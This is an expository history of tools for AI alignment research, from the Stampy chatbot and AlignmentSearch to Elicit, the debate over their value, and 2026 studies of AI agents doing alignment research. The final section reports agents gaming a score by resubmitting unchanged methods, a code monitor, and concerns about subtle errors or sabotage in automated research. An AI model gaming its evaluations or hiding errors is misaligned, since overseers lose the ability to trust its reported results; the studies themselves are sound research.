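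Given the question "What happens when a measure becomes a target?" and the passage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," the model can mark the last seven words as the answer. It cannot invent anything because it only copies, but the copied text can still mislead. For example, the model might copy "advanced AI will be safe because it will only be a tool" from a passage that goes on to explain why this is wrong.

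The third approach is to put the passages into a prompt and have a language model write an answer from them. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, dates from 2020, but Stampy's volunteers adopted it only after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022.

| | Stored human answer | Extracted passage | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Questions that someone has already answered | Anything that a single passage answers | Almost any question, including ones that need several passages |
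| Invented claims | Only the writer's own mistakes, though answers go out of date | None, but an extract can misrepresent its source | Possible even when the model has good sources |
| How to check it | Follow the writer's links or trust the reviewers | Read the text around the extract | Open every cited source and compare it with the answer |

Human answers were also expensive. AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a 2023 funding bid, reports about $100,000 in grants for paid writing fellowships. If all of it went into the roughly 300 answers then on the site, each cost about $330, but the writers also had hundreds more in progress. The bid proposed keeping human answers for common questions and using a chatbot for uncommon ones.

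Answers written by people also need updating. According to the site's answer to *What is Ought's research agenda?*, Ought aimed, as of June 2023, to automate reasoning through Elicit. Three months later, Elicit was a separate company. Because the answer includes a date, readers can at least see that it may be old.

### Chatbots with citations

In 2023 a LessWrong user called ArthurB offered $5,000 for a chatbot that could talk newcomers through common misunderstandings about alignment. *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), slides for an April meeting of Stampy's volunteers, lists five chatbots to demonstrate, including Stampy's own. The volunteers wanted their chatbot to avoid making up claims, cite sources, limit jargon and allow follow-up questions. Alignment researchers interviewed a year earlier had also asked for citations.

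Henri Lemoine, Thomas Lemoine and Fraser Lee, three students at McGill University, built one of the five, AlignmentSearch. They split the alignment dataset into blocks of about 220 tokens and computed an embedding for each (*Introducing AlignmentSearch*, 2023). This cost about $50, because OpenAI had recently cut the price of embeddings roughly 500-fold. For each question, the program gave ChatGPT the closest blocks, with instructions to cite them.

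Ten such blocks total 2,200 tokens, more than GPT-3's context window could hold in 2020. Space was still limited in 2023, so the program kept only the user's last four questions and the chatbot's last reply.

Lemoine and colleagues observed "a massive boost" in quality over plain ChatGPT, and thought AlignmentSearch's answers were at least as good as those of GPT-4 and Bing's chatbot. They based this on their own impressions and gave no scores. One reader asked AlignmentSearch why people think AI is an existential risk. The reply, which had three sources, mentioned a superintelligent system that might turn humans into paper clips, then moved on to the need for safety research. It didn't explain why the system would do this, which would have puzzled a newcomer. Lemoine and colleagues agreed that such failures were a problem and said they saw fewer of them with the full dataset.

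Stampy's volunteers built on AlignmentSearch for their own chatbot. markov (2023) announced it in *AI Safety Chatbot* on 22 December as a very early prototype that might give inaccurate answers even though it cited sources. It ran on GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Users could choose among three difficulty levels, which changed the model's instructions but not the passages it received. Users who pointed at a technical term saw a one-sentence, human-written definition. Below each generated answer, the chatbot suggested related questions, whose human-written answers had a darker background.

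The citations made the answers easier to check, as in Elicit's table of papers, but did not ensure that they were correct. A link shows which passage the model received, but that passage may not support the sentence before the link. The newcomers who most needed a reliable answer were the least able to notice a mismatch. The team collected faulty answers through a form, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*, that asked for the question, the answer and its citations. Such reports help find faults but cannot show how common they are, because users don't report answers that seem fine.

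### What an expert would have needed

markov hoped that the chatbot would also help researchers and engineers who wanted to get up to speed on a topic. That is close to what a newcomer wants. Experts who want to know whether their idea is new have a harder problem, one that respondents to the 2022 survey had described.

Newcomers need only one good explanation of a concept, and there are usually many. If ten texts explain it and a search has an independent 60% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 99.99%. But the idea an expert is looking for may appear in only one old forum post, which the same search would miss 40% of the time.

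An empty result is therefore weak evidence that an idea is new. If the expert initially sees a 50% chance that someone has published it, an empty search lowers this to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. A search that finds 90% of relevant texts would lower it to 9%. Gaps in the collection weaken the evidence further. The dataset behind AlignmentSearch ended in June 2022, so the April 2023 demonstration lacked the most recent ten months of research.

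Stored answers are useless for checking whether an idea is new, because an FAQ won't have an entry on an idea that only one person has had. Generated answers are risky because the model has to write something from the nearest passages, and it may present a loosely related post as an earlier version of the idea. Experts do better with a ranked list of the passages themselves, with dates, because they can tell within a minute whether a post makes the same point.

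AlignmentSearch had a mode that showed the raw search results. Each block of text included its author and title, so a user could look for Paul Christiano's views on a subject even in passages that did not mention his name. Stampy's software could search the titles and abstracts of papers. *AI Alignment Literature* records that Stampy's volunteers had started on the paper search in September 2022. However, most of what they later built and promoted was for the public.

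### Visitors, criticism and money

*Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* invited LessWrong readers to criticize the site in autumn 2023, when it had 280 finished answers. One reader thought the introduction meant almost nothing to someone new to AI because, for example, it described AI systems as growing more capable without explaining what they could do. Another liked the content but found that opened questions piled up on the page, with no way to tell which had led to which.

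Steven Kaas, who led the writers, reported 15,000 unique visitors in the previous 30 days. He added that this was little indication of longer-term traffic, because the team had not yet promoted the site much. The figure also counts everyone who opened a page, so it does not measure how many found an answer or how many were researchers.

There is less evidence about how people used the chatbot. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings* contains notes by someone who watched all the available screen recordings from early June to the beginning of August of one year. Most of the early use came from developers testing the program, often to track down a single fault.

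The December 2023 version of the chatbot always generated its first answer. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot now gives a human-written answer if the site has one and generates an answer only if there is no match. This reduces invented claims but makes matching mistakes more serious, because the chatbot presents a wrongly matched answer as a direct reply, whereas the early search page let visitors choose among five questions.

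In 2026, AISafety.info warned on its fundraising page, *Keep Stampy Alive*, that "Stampy is about to die." By May it had raised $395 of its $40,000 goal. The project had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000, so the donations were enough for about two days at the reduced rate. The remaining staff promised to finish a video with Miles and an improved chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They said they would need more funding to make the chatbot "actually useful as an epistemic rationality assistant", meaning one that helps people reason well.

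## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over whether such tools were worth building

Anyone who builds tools for alignment researchers could be doing alignment research instead, so a tool is worth building only if it saves other people more work than it took to build. Critics doubted that the early tools would do this. They asked whether the builders understood the research and whether companies would soon make something better. They also feared that the tools would help people make AI more capable, and some could not see what Elicit had to do with alignment.

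### Did the builders know the work?

In 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most people who planned to build AI tools for alignment lacked the background to make valuable ones. He accepted that tools can help researchers, as Google search clearly does, and that better ones could in principle speed up alignment research a good deal. But he thought they had to help with the hard problems, such as AI systems that deceive their overseers, and that hardly any of the would-be builders had worked on them. He also thought people usually turned to tool-building to avoid those problems.

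He compared the builders to founders of a startup that makes products for laboratory biologists. He guessed that if none of the founders has much laboratory experience, their chance of making something really useful falls to about a tenth, even if they carefully study how biologists work, and to a hundredth or a thousandth if they don't.

His examples came from his own research. Coding an experiment took him hours to days, but working out which experiment would be useful took weeks to months. If he spent 30 days choosing an experiment and two days coding it, a tool that doubled his coding speed would save one day in 32. Much of his work was also turning vague ideas into mathematical definitions. A theorem-proving program could show that a definition did not let him prove what he wanted, but not how close he was.

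One reader thought Wentworth's estimate of a tenth was too low and guessed that inexperience cuts the chance of success by 30% to 80%. The reader pointed to Google Scholar, spreadsheets and coding assistants, whose makers were not experts in every field that uses them. If an experienced team has a 20% chance of success, one success takes five teams on average. It would take 50 inexperienced teams by Wentworth's estimate and 7 to 25 by the reader's. Both estimates are guesses, but experience is very valuable even by the reader's.

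Jacques Thibodeau, who had worked on the AI Safety Camp survey and the alignment dataset, mostly agreed with Wentworth. He had taken six months away from building tools to learn alignment research in the MATS training programme, and thought even that was probably too short. He planned to keep doing both research and tool-building, so that he could base tools on difficulties he had met himself and every tool would have at least one user. Wentworth had similarly recommended doing the research first, then building for one person or a handful and learning quickly from them.

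They also agreed that a tool would be promising if it displayed what experienced researchers keep track of in their heads, such as the constraints a solution has to meet. They differed more on how much tools could speed up research. Thibodeau aimed for at least a tenfold speedup. Wentworth thought a doubling was plausible but five to ten times was optimistic, because the person using the tool still does most of the important thinking. The reader who had questioned his startup estimate could not name a product that had tripled a researcher's output.

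Wentworth also dismissed tools for brainstorming, arguing that alignment was not short of random ideas. Another reader replied that people tend to keep thinking in the same direction, and that loosely related text from a model could help them change it. Loom seemed well suited to this. Wentworth answered that nearly all such ideas would violate known constraints. An idea with an even chance of meeting each of ten independent constraints has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of meeting them all. Someone who can build up an idea and test it against one constraint at a time needs only about 20 attempts, but has to understand the constraints. That expertise can come from the tool's user instead of its builder.

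Using such tools to find existing mathematics was less controversial. One commenter said that some results in infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of uncertainty developed for alignment, were already known in another field. Another said that the new theory was more general than the old one, but agreed that much of the mathematics alignment needs already exists and that a tool for finding and using it would be very useful.

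Wentworth's objection is strong against builders who guess at what researchers need. It hardly applies to Loom, which Janus built for their own work. It applies partly to the AI Safety Camp team, which asked researchers what they wanted, since people can ask for help with whatever is easiest to describe.

### Helping the wrong research

A tool that speeds up alignment research can usually speed up other AI research too. Logan Riggs, a member of the AI Safety Camp team, accepted in 2022 that such tools could do more harm than good, especially if their makers released them to everyone or had a commercial reason to do so. He wanted to give them only to alignment researchers and to concentrate on work that mainly helps alignment, such as collecting its literature and studying how its researchers work.

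Riggs warned that even announcing a success reveals useful information. OpenAI had released a feature that inserts text into the middle of a passage, but had not explained how it worked. Knowing that it was possible, people Riggs worked with found a way to do it too.

The team's *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* promised to release no dual-use tools and said that the team did not intend to publish its methods, with the exception of the alignment dataset. As a result, outsiders could not try the private tools or measure how much they were used or whether they helped.

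Ought let anyone use Elicit. In April 2022 a reader asked whether this would help careless companies and armed forces, or speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety. Ought replied that the reader was assuming Elicit is very useful, and that if so, it should be very useful for safety as well.

However, a tool that speeds up alignment research and other AI research equally does not change which finishes first. Suppose that, at the present pace, alignment would take 12 years to solve and dangerous AI would arrive in 10. If a tool makes both kinds of research 1.5 times as fast, dangerous AI arrives after 6.7 years and the solution after 8, which is still too late. If it makes alignment research 1.5 times as fast but other AI research only 1.1 times as fast, the solution arrives after 8 years and dangerous AI after 9.1.

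Ought had a partial answer to this. It planned to focus on safety researchers, favoured more altruistic people when choosing collaborators and granting access, and monitored use to prevent misuse. It also hoped that Elicit would encourage AI developers to build systems whose steps people can check. The reader remained uneasy because powerful organizations rarely seem to care enough about large risks, even foreseeable ones such as pandemics.

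The argument is sound in principle, but the tools of 2022 probably did little harm. AI companies had the same models or better ones, and engineers who could write their own interfaces. This is a poor defence of the tools, because if they were too weak to speed up work on capabilities, they probably didn't speed up alignment much either. The type of tool also matters. One commenter was less worried about software for proving abstract theorems than about software that reasons about the design of neural networks.

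### Would companies have built them anyway?

Riggs also asked why alignment researchers should build tools when companies had strong financial reasons to make similar products and would probably make better ones. He listed OpenAI, DeepMind and Ought's Elicit among the likely competitors. He conceded the point, but argued that someone would still have to fit each new model into alignment researchers' work quickly. A team that already had engineers, interface code and a way to collect labelled data could do this sooner.

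The value of that head start depends on how much time the model saves. Suppose a new model can save each of 200 alignment researchers ten hours a month, and a prepared team gets it to them three months before a company's product would. The researchers save 6,000 hours, or about three working years. If four people spent a year preparing, the project has lost a year overall. If the model instead saves each researcher 40 hours a month, the total saved is about 12 working years, three times what the preparation took. This fits the team's plan, which depended on a much stronger model than GPT-3.

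By December 2022 the team had noted that companies were already making some of the tools its respondents had suggested, such as the coding assistant Copilot. ChatGPT had just appeared, with a general interface for drafting, summarizing and answering questions. So the objection largely holds for general writing and reading aids. It is weaker for the collection of alignment texts, which no company had a clear reason to assemble. The students behind AlignmentSearch could use it as soon as they wanted to build a chatbot.

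### What Elicit had to do with alignment

Elicit faced a different complaint, about its relevance to alignment. Ought had won support for testing Paul Christiano's ideas about factored cognition, but had since turned to Elicit. In the comments on an annual review of AI safety organizations, written for donors, one reader said they were confused about how Ought's 2021 work was relevant to alignment. They found Elicit really cool but not very related to it.

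Stuhlmüller gave two reasons for building Elicit. First, it tested whether process-based systems could keep up with systems trained end to end, so Ought wanted to push the approach as far as the language models of the time allowed. Second, he thought AI should become at least as helpful for working out what is true and making good plans, including plans for governing AI, as it is for persuading people and pursuing goals that are easy to measure.

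Another commenter, who did not work at Ought, compared Elicit to engineering, where some methods work very well although their assumptions never quite hold, and others look fine in theory but fail in practice. The commenter suggested that working on a difficult but manageable problem might show which obstacles alignment researchers had exaggerated and which they had missed.

Stuhlmüller's first reason does not depend on who uses Elicit, because a question about creatine can test a method of building AI as well as a question about alignment can. But Elicit's popularity could not show that the method was competitive, because people may use a product for its answers regardless of how it was built. Ought also argued that process-based systems were already ahead, since most software uses little machine learning. A reader thought the comparison should include human brains, which seem to learn mostly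 from outcomes and are hard to inspect.

The second reason does depend on the users, and the critics had a better case on this point. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Ought's theory of change*, defined success broadly, as much more good reasoning by experts and non-experts. They hoped for benefits in AI governance and alignment, but also in psychological well-being, economic development and climate change. Ought admitted at the time that it was not supporting safety research very well. Elicit was a minor direct service to alignment researchers in 2022, and its later customers came largely from other fields.

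### Research by AI agents in 2026

In 2022, critics and builders of these tools were arguing partly about models that did not exist yet. By 2026, researchers could test AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a long task by itself. Two studies from the summer of 2026 reached very different results, mainly because they gave agents different kinds of tasks.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and revealing private information. Kirchner was also the lead author of the 2022 paper on the alignment dataset.

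For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour. Another program scored the model on three to five public tests. The agents could not use the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a monitor checked their code.

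The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model starts at 0.6 and training raises it to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, the method has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the shares from n tests. If a method closes 75% of the gap on two tests but none of it on a third, its overall score is zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

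Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the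 best human proposal.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky ones. If all the methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by three points, the best of 150 would look about eight points better than it is. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would look about three points better.

Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference in a comparison of 30 runs with 30 others. The literature survey may have mattered more. Without it, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on one failure, compared with 29.4% with it, though each figure comes from a single run. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method, which could raise their score by chance.

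In a further experiment, a weaker Claude model chose training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the gap on the automated audit whose results the weaker model had been working to improve, compared with 72% for the released version.

Chen and colleagues restrict their conclusions to failures that public tests or automated audits can measure. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they tested for damage only to mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. An earlier version had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and described the benchmarks as objective, which the later version does not.

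Much of alignment research has no such test. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI agents are likely to produce convincing work with undetected systematic errors, even if they are not trying to sabotage it. One task they give as an example is deciding what a good result on an imperfect test implies about whether a system is aligned.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without a fixed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

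The human reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews and first ideas impressed the reviewers. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human reviewers, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

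Kirgis and colleagues stress that they studied only two papers and that the reviewers knew an AI system had written the submissions. Some of the team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they say this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

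These results support Wentworth's view that choosing worthwhile experiments is harder to automate than coding them. But they also show a limit to that view, because once people had defined a failure and used their expertise to choose good tests for it, agents could find useful methods without an expert's suggestions.

Both studies also strengthen the argument that companies would build the most powerful tools. They used general commercial models, and Chen and colleagues' agents compiled their own survey of the literature instead of relying on a collection prepared years earlier. Only the tests, rules and monitoring were specific to alignment.

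Neither study measured whether agents speed up alignment more than capabilities, so the dual-use objection is unaffected. The studies also don't address whether Elicit served alignment researchers. Neither compared people working with and without the tools built before 2023, so they don't show that any of those tools helped.
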